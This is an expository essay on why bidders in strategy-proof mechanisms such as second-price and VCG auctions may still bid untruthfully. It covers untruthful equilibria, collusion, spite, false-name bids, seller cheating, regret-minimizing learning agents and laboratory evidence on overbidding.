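Bidders can also lie without losing anything. Suppose two bidders value an item at 60 and 50, and the first bids 0 while the second bids 100. The second wins, pays nothing and gains 50. The first gains nothing, but to win she would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for an item she values at 60. Neither can do better by changing only their own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The item goes to the bidder who values it less, and the seller gets nothing.

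Both bidders in this equilibrium may want the highest payoff, know the theorem and submit the bids they intended. Given the other's bid, each would earn the same by bidding truthfully as by lying. Only the premise about ties rules this equilibrium out, and the theorem does not justify that premise, because weak dominance allows ties.

Any pair of bids in which the first bidder bids 50 or less and the second bids 60 or more is also an equilibrium that gives the item to the wrong person. In other equilibria, the right person wins at the wrong price, for instance when the first bids 60 and the second bids 10.

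All of these equilibria require a bidder to be sure of something about the other's bid. If the first bidder thinks there is even a small chance that her rival will bid between 0 and 60, bidding 60 is better than bidding 0. One might therefore dismiss these equilibria on the grounds that real bidders would never reach them.

Simple learning programs do reach some of them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, had two programs bid against each other in millions of second-price auctions. The programs were regret-minimizing agents, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed bid in hindsight. They used multiplicative weights, which makes a bid more likely the better it would have done so far. One had a value of 1 and the other 0.5, and neither could bid above its value.

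After a short initial phase, the program with the higher value won every time, as it would have with truthful bidding, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. Its bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, since all of them won. The other program lost whatever it bid, so raising its bids to 0.5 gained it nothing, and they stayed scattered below that. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this happens with any two different values when the programs choose from a finite list of bids. Each program adjusted its bids to increase its payoff, but many bids gave the same payoff, so it did not learn to bid its true value.

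### Requiring every equilibrium to come out right

One response is to accept only mechanisms in which such equilibria do no harm. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, start from a target, which is the outcome that the designer wants for each combination of true preferences. A mechanism securely implements the target if it meets two conditions:

- Participants have dominant strategies that produce the target outcome.
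- Every Nash equilibrium produces the target outcome, including any in which people lie.

In a strategy-proof mechanism, a lie is never strictly better than the truth. A set of lies is therefore an equilibrium exactly when each liar would do equally well by switching to the truth while the others go on lying. Saijo and colleagues define the rectangular property, which requires every such set of lies to lead to the same outcome as the truth. They prove that a target is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property.

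The second-price auction fails the test. If two bidders value the item at 60 and 50 but bid 0 and 100 respectively, each would be no better or worse off switching alone to a truthful bid. With those false bids, the second bidder gets the item for nothing, whereas if both bid truthfully, the first gets it for 50.

The auction also lacks non-bossiness, a simpler property that the test implies, which means that nobody can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. In a second-price auction, a loser with a value of 50 can raise her bid to 55 and make the winner pay 5 more without changing her own payoff.

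Some mechanisms do pass. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a Groves mechanism, from the same family as VCG, for people with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite point on a scale and likes other points less the further they are from it. Suppose two people share an office, and one wants it at 18 degrees and the other at 24. Each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their ideal. The landlord sets the thermostat to the average of the ideals they report and charges each person the square of the difference between that temperature and the *other* person's reported ideal.

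If both people are truthful, the office is at 21 degrees. The first person suffers a discomfort of 9 and pays 9, a total of 18. If he reports 16, the office is at 20 degrees and his discomfort falls to 4, but he pays 16, so his total rises to 20. If he reports 20, his total is also 20. Any lie changes the temperature and raises his total, whatever the other person reports. Truth is his only best reply, so there is only one equilibrium and nobody is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

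Cason and colleagues compared two strategy-proof mechanisms in the laboratory, a "secure" one with a single equilibrium and another with many. People told the truth, their dominant strategy, clearly more often under the secure mechanism.

But secure implementation excludes many desirable rules. Saijo and colleagues show that in a standard model of voting, where preferences are single-peaked and nobody makes payments, every securely implementable rule either has a dictator or sometimes picks an outcome when another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. For all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, no securely implementable rule always maximises the total benefit.

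### Which untruthful equilibria to expect

Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical strategy-proofness*, use a weaker requirement that concerns only the bad equilibria people might plausibly play. They judge plausibility by a pattern found in experiments, where people make mistakes but choose an option more often if it has a higher expected payoff. In a later version of the paper, *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, they call such behaviour payoff-monotone. An equilibrium is plausible if payoff-monotone behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it.

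A dominant strategy never has a lower expected payoff than any other strategy, so a payoff-monotone bidder uses it at least as often as any other. This rules out the equilibrium with bids of 0 and 100, because the first bidder would have to bid 0 almost always and 60 almost never, even though 60 is never the worse bid. Velez and Brown report that an equilibrium of the second-price auction is not plausible if it gives the item to the wrong bidder.

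However, some equilibria with the wrong price are plausible. In their example, the possible bids are 1, 2 and 3, one bidder has a value of 3 and the other a value of 2, and both know this. The first bids 3, and the second bids 1 or 2 with equal probability. The second loses either way, so she has almost no reason to prefer one bid to the other, and choosing them about equally often is payoff-monotone. The seller gets 1.50 on average instead of 2. The learning programs above settled into a similar pattern, with the same two values in every auction.

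Whether such equilibria survive depends on what the bidders know about each other. Every bidder is truthful at least some of the time, so a lie lowers a bidder's expected payoff if it would do worse than the truth against some combination of truthful rivals she considers possible. Suppose that bids are whole numbers and a bidder values the item at 50. Underbidding lowers her expected payoff if she thinks the highest rival value might be 49, and overbidding lowers it if she thinks that value might be 51. Velez and Brown prove that when every bidder is unsure in this way about the values next to her own, every plausible equilibrium gives the item to the right person at the right price. They also prove that a strategy-proof mechanism has only good plausible equilibria, whatever the participants know about each other, if and only if it is non-bossy.

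This makes some mechanisms acceptable that secure implementation rules out. Suppose two people each own a house and each prefers the other's. Each points to a house, and they swap if each points to the other's. If both point to their own, they don't swap and neither can change that alone, so this is an equilibrium and the mechanism is not secure. But pointing to the other's house is a dominant strategy, which a payoff-monotone owner follows at least half the time. Against such an owner, pointing to the other's house is clearly better, so the swap is the only plausible equilibrium.

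Velez and Brown compare their theory of the second-price auction with data from an experiment by James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim. People in the experiment bid with the same sets of values under two conditions. When bidders knew only their own values, 68% of bids equalled the bidder's value, and the average price was 56.3, close to the average second-highest value of 56.5. When they knew everyone's values, only 51% of bids equalled the bidder's value, and the average price rose to 60.7.

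The direction of this result fits the theory, which allows wrong prices only in the second condition, but the theory does not explain why prices went up rather than down. Losing bidders raised their bids in a pattern that the experimenters attributed to spite. A bidder who knows she will lose can act on spite without losing money, as long as she bids below the winner's value. The ties did not make anybody lie, but they let bidders' other motives determine their bids.

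The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound when bidders have only slight doubts about a rival's value. Velez and Brown point out that their theorem holds even if the probability that a rival has some other value is tiny, but the expected loss from lying is then tiny too. Their result may apply only to behaviour that is already very close to equilibrium, and they leave open how close.

### What bidders need to believe about each other

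Computer scientists who design software bidders have argued that a proof is of little use unless everybody knows about it. In *Realising Common Knowledge Assumptions in Agent Auctions*, Guerin and Tadjouddine (2006) consider programs that move between auction houses and encounter unfamiliar rules. They argue that even if truthful bidding is an equilibrium strategy, it may not be rational unless this is common knowledge, meaning that all the bidders know it, all know that the others know it, and so on. *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions* (Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, 2008) applies this requirement to strategy-proofness as well.

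For mechanisms that are only Bayesian incentive compatible, they are right to worry. In the auction where the winner pays half of what she reported, our bidder's best reply to an honest rival was to report her true value of 60. Suppose she suspects that he has mistaken it for an ordinary first-price auction and will report half his value, which is at most 100. His report then cannot exceed 50, so she is certain to win if she reports 50, and she pays 25 and gains 35. Reporting 60 also wins, but she pays 30 and gains only 30. She should lie, even though she understands the rules, because she doubts that he does. If he doubts that she understands them, he may have a reason to lie too.

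In the second-price auction, the same suspicion does not change the bidder's best strategy, because the inequality holds even when her rival bids foolishly. She needs to know that truth is her own best strategy, but she does not need to know what her rival knows. The claim by Tadjouddine and colleagues is therefore too strong for the choice of a single bid. It is better supported for predicting the whole result, since a seller forecasting the price has to know what all the bidders will do, and so does a buyer deciding whether to enter.

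This independence from beliefs about others is the best defence of the step from "cannot gain by lying" to "will tell the truth". In a first-price auction, a bidder's equilibrium bid of 30 is right only if her beliefs about her rival are correct, and he must have worked out the same equilibrium and expect her to play it. Barthe and colleagues add that games often have several Nash equilibria, so players may have to communicate to settle on one, and that calculating even one can be hard for a computer with all the relevant information. A prediction of truthful bidding in a second-price auction needs none of this. Both predictions can fail because they depend on the bidders' motives and care, but the first-price prediction also depends on their beliefs about each other.

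Dominance also makes untruthful equilibria weaker predictions. In a strategy-proof mechanism, anyone who lies in equilibrium is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, but under a Bayesian guarantee each participant can strictly prefer to lie. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, constructs a game in which two people each report one of two types. Each loses 1 if exactly one of them lies, and neither loses anything otherwise. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible because truth is the best reply to truth. But both lying is also an equilibrium, since anyone who switched to the truth alone would lose 1.

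The revelation principle, which allows theorists to consider only truthful mechanisms, guarantees that truth-telling is an equilibrium, but there may be others. Whitmeyer calls it a "principle of optimism". He proves that a designer can rely on it in every setting only if she always assumes that participants will play the equilibrium she likes best.

When the designer can use payments, she can often make truth-telling the only equilibrium. Whitmeyer does this by adding large enough transfers that average out to zero for each participant if the others are truthful, but not if they lie. The designer's expected payoff stays as close as she likes to what it was without the transfers. The method requires private values and independent types, and it sets no limit on what a participant may have to pay.

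### Believing that truth is best

When truth-telling is a dominant strategy, a bidder doesn't need to think about her rivals, but she still has to believe that telling the truth is best for her. Barthe and colleagues count "a predictive model of how agents will decide to behave" as part of mechanism design. They warn that participants who are not convinced that a mechanism is truthful may start to strategise unpredictably.

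Barthe and colleagues cite a study of school choice in Denver and New Orleans by Betheny Gross, Michael DeArmond and Patrick Denice. Officials in both cities told parents to list as many schools as they could, in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it. They often followed strategies based on mistaken ideas of how the match worked.

The same problem arises when the bidder is a program. Kang and Parkes, who proposed monitoring a mechanism's inputs and outputs, began by asking why participants should trust a claim of strategy-proofness. Guerin and Tadjouddine show that it is not feasible for a program to work out the properties of an arbitrary set of auction rules unless somebody restricts the form of the rules or supplies information about their properties. A published certificate supplies such information. A bidder programmed to run the checker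 and bid its value whenever the certificate passes needs nothing more to bid truthfully, because the programmer has already built in the right belief and a way of breaking ties.

A certificate can also give one bidder a reason to expect truthful bids from others, but only if she thinks they have checked it too. Mittelmann and Perrussel's *An Epistemic Logic for Reasoning about Strategies in General Auctions* provides a formal language for this kind of reasoning. A software bidder can use this language to represent what the other bidders know about the auction's properties, as well as what it knows about their values.

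*The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms* (Masuda, Mikami and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on human bidders that changed little other than the belief. Students in Osaka bid in a version of the Vickrey auction that sold two identical items. All of them learned the rules and took a quiz on them. Some then received written advice that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their valuations, whatever the others bid, and were asked to consider carefully whether this was true.

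The advice raised the share of truthful bids from 20.6% to 46.9%. To find out how many students were just obeying the experimenter, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice to bidders in an auction where winners paid their own bids and the advice was false. They found that much of the increase in the Vickrey auction could not be explained by obedience. So a good part of the lying had come from not knowing that truth was best. Even among the students who had read the advice, more than half of the bids were untruthful.

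## When lying pays although the proof is correct

No student in the Osaka experiment could have earned more by lying than by bidding truthfully. In some other auctions, a bidder can gain more by lying even though the proof of strategy-proofness is correct, because the bidder's payoffs or options differ from those in the model. For example, a payoff defined as value minus price leaves out anything the bidder gains or loses elsewhere, and an inequality that changes one participant's bid at a time does not cover a person who controls two participants' bids.

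### Values that depend on what others know

Suppose two companies bid for an oil lease in a second-price auction. Each has a survey figure that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the other's, and the lease is worth the average of the two figures to whichever company wins. The first company's figure is 40. The other's is 50 on average, so the first company's best estimate of the lease's value is 45. If both companies bid their best estimates, the first loses money every time it wins.

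The first company wins only if its rival's figure is below 40. If that figure is 20, the lease is worth 30, but the first company has to pay the rival's bid, which is the average of 20 and 50, or 35. It therefore loses 5, and it would lose the same amount for any other rival figure below 40. Economists call this the winner's curse. Winning is bad news about the item because it means that the other bidders' information was less favourable.

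In the argument with *v* and *p*, *v* was a fixed number. Here the company has no private value to report, and a low *p* is a sign that the lease is worth less. The company's best bid also depends on how its rival bids. If its survey figure is 40, it should bid 40 against a rival who bids his own survey figure, but no more than 20 against one who adds 20 to his. Against a rival who bids his own estimate, it should bid less than 25, and so it always loses. The format therefore has no dominant strategy for these companies, although its rules are the same as before.

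### Collusion and spite

Suppose that two bidders with private values value an item at 60 and 50. If both bid truthfully, the first wins, pays 50 and gains 10. If the second agrees to bid 0 and there is no minimum price, the first pays nothing and gains 60. He can give the second bidder half of the extra 50 after the auction, which leaves both better off at the seller's expense.

The inequality holds throughout. When the first bidder bids 60, the second earns nothing in the auction whether she bids 50 or 0. Her reward comes from a payment that the formula doesn't include. The second-price rule also helps the bidders keep their agreement. The first bidder still bids 60, so if the second broke her promise and outbid him, she would pay 60 for something worth 50 to her. In a first-price auction, he could get the item cheaply only by bidding close to 0, and she could then outbid him with a bid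 only slightly above his.

A spiteful bidder can gain from lying without a partner. Suppose a bidder values the item at 50 and minds each unit her rival gains a quarter as much as losing a unit herself. Her rival bids truthfully, and his value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If she is already bidding *b*, above her value, raising her bid by one unit adds about a 1 in 100 chance that she wins and loses *b* − 50, an expected loss of (*b* − 50)/100. It also costs her rival one unit whenever his value is above *b*, which gives her an expected benefit of (100 − *b*)/400. These are equal at a bid of 60, so overbidding by 10 is her best strategy given her preferences.

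Companies can have a commercial reason to behave like this. A competitor who pays more today has less to spend in the next auction.

### Auctions that come round again

A proof that truthful bidding is best in one auction does not automatically extend to a series of auctions. Suppose a seller auctions two items one after the other, and a bidder with 60 to spend values each at 60. Her rival bids 55 for the first and 10 for the second. If she bids truthfully, she wins the first item for 55, gains 5, and cannot afford the second. If she bids 30 each time, she loses the first, wins the second for 10, and gains 50.

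Advertising software routinely applies this idea by multiplying each value by a factor and bidding the result, a technique called pacing. The bidder above used a factor of one half. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) describes pacing as the usual practice for bidders with a budget or a target return on their spending, and as optimal to within the value of a single item. These competent, self-interested bidders hardly ever bid their values.

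Sellers also learn from earlier bids. Suppose a seller uses today's highest bid as tomorrow's minimum price. A bidder with a value of 60 faces a rival who bids 10 on both days. If she bids 60 today, she gains 50, but tomorrow she has to pay 60 and gains nothing. If she bids 20 today, she still wins and gains 50, and tomorrow she gains another 40. Each auction is strategy-proof by itself, but a truthful bid in the first costs her 40 in the second.

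Truthful bidding can remain optimal in repeated auctions if nothing a bidder does today affects what she will pay later. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper on sharing network capacity in data centres, proves that bidding what the current round is worth is a weakly dominant strategy in a series of second-price auctions. The proof assumes a price-taking market, in which a bidder's own bids do not move prices. This condition fails if the seller adjusts the minimum price or if rivals adapt to what they have seen.

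### One bidder, several names

In an online auction, one person may be able to register as two bidders. This doesn't help her when a single item is for sale, because her second bid can only raise the price she pays. When two items are sold through the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), a bidder who would lose under one identity can win and pay nothing by using two.

A winner in a VCG auction pays the value that the other participants lose because she takes part, as measured by their bids. Suppose one bidder offers 100 for a pair of items and nothing for either alone, while another values the pair at 80. If the second bidder reports her value truthfully, she loses. But if she registers under two names, Ann and Beth, and bids 100 for one item as Ann and 100 for the other as Beth, her bids total 200 and she wins both. She pays nothing under either name, because the other participants' bids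 would yield at most 100 without Ann and still yield 100 with her, and the same is true of Beth.

Ann's price is the amount by which her presence reduces the others' total value. Without her, the others could get a total of 100, either from the rival's bid for the pair or from Beth's bid for one item. With her, they still get 100, because Beth has her item. Ann therefore pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does Beth. Our bidder gets a pair worth 80 to her for free, the rival who values it at 100 gets nothing, and the seller earns nothing.

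| Our bidder's reports | Winner | She pays | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name, 80 for the pair | Rival | 0 | 0 |
| One name, 200 for the pair | Our bidder | 100 | −20 |
| Two names, 60 for one item each | Our bidder | 80 | 0 |
| Two names, 100 for one item each | Our bidder | 0 | 80 |

The second row shows that the theorem holds for lies told under one name, where overbidding makes her pay the rival's full 100. Under two names, each false bid lowers the price that the other name pays, much as one colluding bidder helps another. Using two names is risky if she doesn't know the rival's bid. If he had bid 150, Ann and Beth would each have paid 50, a total of 100 for something worth 80.

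The proof treats the list of participants as given. The auctioneer must find out whether each name on it belongs to a different person.

### A seller who invents a bid

So far the seller has followed the rules. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the winner normally sees only her own bid and the price. If she bids 60 and the next-highest bid is 50, a dishonest seller can claim that somebody bid 59 and charge her 59. She cannot tell, because an honest auction could produce the same price.

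Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li developed a theory of such cheating in 2020. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) explains that the theory considers departures from the rules that have an "innocent explanation", meaning that everything a bidder observes could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is credible if the seller cannot profit from cheating without being detected. The first-price sealed-bid auction is credible because the winner knows what she bid and therefore what she owes, but the second-price auction is not, because the seller can always claim that the two highest bids were equal.

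Akbarpour and Li cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted that he had charged an elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

If bidders expect a seller to do this every time, they are in effect bidding in a first-price auction, and a certificate for the second-price rule doesn't help them. In the usual symmetrical case with one rival, a bidder with a value of 60 should again bid 30.

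Dianat and Freer tested this with 285 people at the University of East Anglia. The computer put them into groups of two buyers and one seller for ten rounds and reshuffled the groups anonymously after each round, so that sellers could not build a reputation. Each buyer received a random value between 0 and 100. The seller kept the revenue in all groups, but had decisions to make in only some of them. In those groups, the instructions stated the second-price rule, but also that the seller could sell to either buyer and charge anything up to that buyer's bid. The table gives bids as a fraction of the bidder's value.

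| Auction | Predicted bid | Estimated average bid | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, computer sets the price | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |
| Second-price, seller sets the price | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |

Buyers bid less when the seller could cheat, but far more than the theory predicts, partly because they also bid too much in the first-price auction, where nobody could cheat, and partly because most sellers overcharged less than they could have. Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 3 never overcharged, 22 did so in some rounds and 23 in every round, but only 6 charged the winner's full bid every time. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids. They were more likely to overcharge when the gap was wide.

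These figures make it possible to work out whether lying would have paid. Suppose that the seller takes a share *a* of the gap, so that a winner who bids *b* pays *ab* + (1 − *a*) times the rival's bid. If the rival bids some fixed fraction of a value between 0 and 100, the winner's expected gain is proportional to

*vb* − *ab*² − (1 − *a*)*b*²/2

The buyer's expected gain is largest at *b* = *v*/(1 + *a*). The best bid is therefore *v* with an honest seller (*a* = 0) and half of *v* with a seller who takes everything (*a* = 1). With *a* = 0.6, a buyer with a value of 60 should bid 37.50, and bidding truthfully would earn her about a third less. The average buyer in the experiment bid about 50 and got roughly nine-tenths of the best available gain.

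Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers disliked breaking a rule, so they ran a further treatment with 72 people. Sellers had the same powers, but the instructions no longer mentioned a second-price rule. Sellers now took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers lowered their bids to 0.75 of their values, almost exactly as in the first-price auction. The stated rule had therefore influenced sellers somewhat, even though nothing enforced it. Buyers could not stay out of the auction, so the experiment cannot measure how many customers a seller would lose by having a reputation for cheating. Dianat and Freer suggest that sellers could be required to publish the two highest bids.

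### Telling a false value to one's own agent

Many online advertisers use a website to report what an advertisement is worth to them, and a program then bids for them in a long series of auctions. The proof covers the program's bids in the auctions, but the advertiser chooses what to report to the program.

Kolumbus and Nisan studied both steps for regret-minimizing agents. In their example, two users report values of 1 and 0.5. Under multiplicative weights, each agent keeps a weight for every allowed bid and picks a bid with probability proportional to that bid's weight. After each auction, it calculates what every possible bid would have earned. In one common version, it then multiplies each bid's weight by *e*^(*η* × payoff), where *η*, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

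The proof that the low-value agent never settles on bidding 0.5 follows the weights of both agents, and it is easiest to see with bids in hundredths:

1. The low-value agent has 51 possible bids, from 0 to 0.50. None ever earns more than 0.50 does, so the probability of that bid never falls below its starting level of 1 in 51.
2. Whenever the low-value agent bids 0.50, the high-value agent would lose by bidding less and would gain by bidding more. Its weights on low bids therefore shrink by a constant factor again and again. The expected number of times it bids low is limited, however long the series lasts.
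3. Once the high-value agent has stopped bidding low, the other agent loses whatever it does, because it may not bid above its reported value. All its bids earn 0, and the update multiplies all their weights by *e*⁰, which is 1.

From then on, the losing agent's probabilities stop changing. Higher bids did better in only a few early auctions, too few to drive the weights on low bids to zero. The agent also has no regret to reduce, since no fixed bid would have earned it anything in the later auctions.

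The losing bid sets the price. If the loser's bids were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the price would average 0.25. In the simulation it averaged about 0.27 because the few early auctions made the higher bids somewhat more likely.

Now suppose that the first user's true value is 0.4, while the second user still truthfully reports a value of 0.5. If the first user reports 0.4, his agent almost always loses. If he reports a value of 1, the two agents behave as above. His agent then wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, so he gains about 0.13 per win.

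The losing agent's higher bids are at least as likely as its lower ones, so in at least a fifth of the auctions the price is between 0.4 and 0.5, and he loses money. In each of those auctions a truthful bid would have been better, as the theorem states. His gain comes from the other auctions. The theorem compares two bids against the *same* rival bids, but his false report changes what the rival's agent learns to bid. If he had reported 0.4, the rival's agent would have become the winner, with bids above 0.4, but because he reported 1, it became the loser, with bids scattered all the way down to 0.

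Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of reports a meta-game. If the lower report is fixed, the user with the higher report does best to exaggerate as much as possible. His agent then abandons low bids sooner, which leaves the loser's bids closer to evenly spread and the price closer to half of the lower report. Exaggerating is profitable as long as the lower report is less than roughly twice his true value. If the second user had claimed 0.9, the price would have averaged at least about 0.45 and the first user would have lost money by lying. The meta-game has many equilibria, and in some the item goes to the user who values it less. Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to predict which equilibrium users would reach or how much the seller would earn.

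The first-price auction has no dominant strategy, but it is better for honest users. The winner pays its own bid. If that bid is below the rival's value, the rival can profit by outbidding it, so the losing agent keeps receiving useful signals. In the simulations, the high-value agent ended up winning at a price close to the other agent's value, as in a truthful second-price auction. A user who expects this outcome can gain at most a vanishing amount by misinforming his agent.

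The problem also arises outside auctions. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) model two firms that use agents to decide how much to produce. With true costs of 1/2 per unit, each firm's profit is 1/36. One firm can raise its profit to 1/32 by telling its agent that its cost is only 3/8. Its agent then produces more, and the other firm's agent responds by producing less. When both firms misreport their costs, each earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest. Even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misinforming its agent, if committing to some other action would draw a better response from the opponent. A regret-minimizing agent never commits this way on its own, because it only looks for the best reply to what the others have done.

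### Which learning programs, and which auctions

The proof above covers only agents that use multiplicative weights and have fixed values. Kolumbus and Nisan have a weaker result for the wider class of "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose an action that has done clearly worse than another so far. If two such agents settle into a stable pattern in a second-price auction, the one with the higher value always wins, but their result does not determine the price. In simulations with another well-known method, follow the perturbed leader, the average price was again about 0.26.

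Advertisers' values may well stay the same for a day or a week while a platform runs a huge number of auctions, but the set of competitors usually changes from one auction to the next. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore expect sellers to lose less in practice than in their simulations, though they do not know how much less.

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that agents using multiplicative weights also fail to become truthful in a broad class of other strategy-proof auctions without randomness, unless the losing agent learns much faster than the winning one. A much faster loser can shift nearly all its weight to the truthful bid while the winner is still bidding low. A loser that learns at the same speed or more slowly stops receiving signals before it can make that shift, so two bidders with identical software do not reach the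 truthful outcome.

Redrawing bidders' values for every auction also changes the result. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Zhe Feng and colleagues found truthful bidding in second-price auctions where each agent's value was redrawn every round. An agent that loses one round may have the higher value in the next, so it keeps learning. Kolumbus and Nisan note another difference, that the agents in that work began with a long phase of random bidding. Studies of Q-learning, a different method that updates its estimate only for the action just taken, also found truthful bids in second-price auctions, but collusion in first-price ones. Learning agents therefore do bid truthfully in some settings. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, this depends mainly on whether the same bidder keeps winning.

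The auctioneer can add variation if the bidders do not supply enough. Aggarwal and colleagues use auctions in which bidding truthfully is strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. For example, the auctioneer can run a second-price auction most of the time, but occasionally pick a bidder and draw a price at random between 0 and 1. She gets the item at that price if her bid is at least as high. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.4 then misses a profitable purchase whenever the price falls between 0.4 and 0.5. She loses (0.5 − 0.4)²/2 = 0.005 on average per random offer. If she gets one such offer in every hundred auctions, she loses about 50 over a million auctions, which a learning agent can detect.

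In such an auction, the bids of any mean-based regret-minimizing agents converge to the values their users reported. A user then gains almost nothing by lying to the agent, because the false report no longer affects what the other agents learn. The random part can be small enough to leave the auction nearly identical to the original.

Random offers reduce the seller's revenue in the short run because they sometimes give the item to the wrong bidder, but making them rarer slows learning. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the seller's revenue over *T* auctions with what truthful bidders would have paid. If the seller uses the same rules throughout, the shortfall grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million auctions, ignoring constants. If the seller starts with an auction designed for teaching and switches to the ordinary second-price auction at a date fixed in advance, the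 shortfall grows only as the square root of *T*, or about 1,000. The date has to be independent of the bids because bidders could otherwise have a reason to influence it.

These agents could not bid above their reported values. Citing earlier work, Aggarwal and colleagues note that without that limit, a seller who chooses the auction rules strategically can take the entire surplus from mean-based learners whose values change every round. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) seeks regret-minimizing bidding algorithms that a strategic auctioneer cannot exploit in this way.

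### Agents that pay each other

A losing agent that is indifferent between all its bids is also cheap to bribe. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies users who can instruct their agents to pay other agents according to what those agents bid. Suppose two users have values of 1 and 0.5, and the high-value user's agent always bids 1 and pays the other agent 0.01 whenever that agent bids 0. The low-value agent would otherwise earn nothing, so it learns to bid 0. The seller then earns nothing, and the high-value user gains 0.99 per auction instead of the 0.73 he would gain if the agents learned without payments.

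To make the arrangement hold, the high-value user also instructs his agent to pay the others a very large sum if it ever bids anything except its true value. That makes bidding 1 the agent's dominant strategy, so no rival can expect to win at a profit or cheaply persuade it to bid less. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that no user can then gain more than a tiny amount by changing instructions. The result holds for every regret-minimizing algorithm and any number of bidders, provided that the two highest values differ.

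They also prove that it is never an equilibrium for all users to forgo such payments in a second-price auction. The same is true of first-price auctions with mean-based agents, although the seller still earns something there when there are two bidders. The analysis covers users' incentives but does not address how users would arrive at these instructions. In the second-price version, the winning agent bids its exact value in every round, and only agents that would have lost anyway lie.

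## How people behave when truth is the best strategy

Experimenters can remove most of the conditions that make lying profitable even when truth-telling has been correctly proved to be the best strategy. In a laboratory auction, bidders have little chance to collude, nobody can register twice, and the auctioneer follows the rules. The experimenter also sets each bidder's private value by promising to pay that bidder a stated amount for the item if they win. Someone with a value of $20 who wins at a price of $15 earns $5. Since the experimenter knows each bidder's value, they can calculate the bid deviation, which is the bid minus the private value.

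Under these conditions, a bidder can't earn more money by lying. If she still bids untruthfully, she must want something other than money, not know that truth is best, be indifferent between truth and a lie, or have submitted a bid she did not intend.

### Bids above value

In early experiments, people bid too much. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, studied auctions in which each bidder knew her own value exactly, but a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. Bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy in this setting, but prices in the sealed second-price auctions stayed above the level that truthful bids would have produced. Prices in the ascending auctions soon settled close to that level.

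Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Groups of five or ten bid for one item, and each bidder had a random value between $0 and $28.30. After every auction, all bidders saw each bid listed next to the corresponding value. With five bidders, 67.2% of bids were more than five cents above the bidder's value, 27.0% were within five cents of it, and 5.7% were lower. Bidders tended to add a fixed amount, about $1.08 on average, whatever their value was.

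These students did move their bids in the right direction when the pricing rule changed. In first-price auctions with five bidders, 92% of their bids were below their values. Kagel and Levin also invented a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid and the equilibrium bid is above the bidder's value. There, about 90% of bids were above value. But in the second-price auction, most of the students still did not bid their value, which is always the best bid under that rule.

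Bidders also learned little from practice. Only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their value in at least the last five auctions of their series. With five bidders, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so any one bidder lost money in only about one auction in twenty. A student who overbid and won usually still paid less than her value, which made overbidding look like a good idea. Kagel and Levin found no sign that bidders who lost money switched to truthful bids for the rest of the session.

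Harstad (2000), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, also found substantial overbidding among bidders with experience of second-price auctions, although experience of an ascending auction moved bids closer to true values. Kagel and Levin point out that an earlier experiment by James Cox and colleagues, which seemed to show that bidders learn to be truthful, prohibited bids above value and so made the most common mistake impossible.

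### Bids in both directions

Later experiments found more underbidding. *A novel experimental test of truthful bidding in second-price auctions* (Rosato and Tymula, 2024) compares its results with those of several earlier experiments, including one by David Cooper and Hanming Fang and one by Rodney Garratt and colleagues with participants who were used to bidding on eBay.

| Experiment | Below value | At value | Above value |
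|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin, five bidders | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| Kagel and Levin, ten bidders | 10% | 33% | 58% |
| Cooper and Fang | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| Garratt and colleagues | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Rosato and Tymula, money vouchers | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Rosato and Tymula, mugs | 51% | 13% | 36% |

In Rosato and Tymula's experiment at the University of Sydney, 78 participants each made one bid for a voucher worth up to 20 Australian dollars and one for a university travel mug. Each faced a single opponent. For the voucher, 31 people bid what it was worth to them, 27 bid less and 20 bid more. Overbids averaged $4.73 above value, and underbids averaged $2.69 below.

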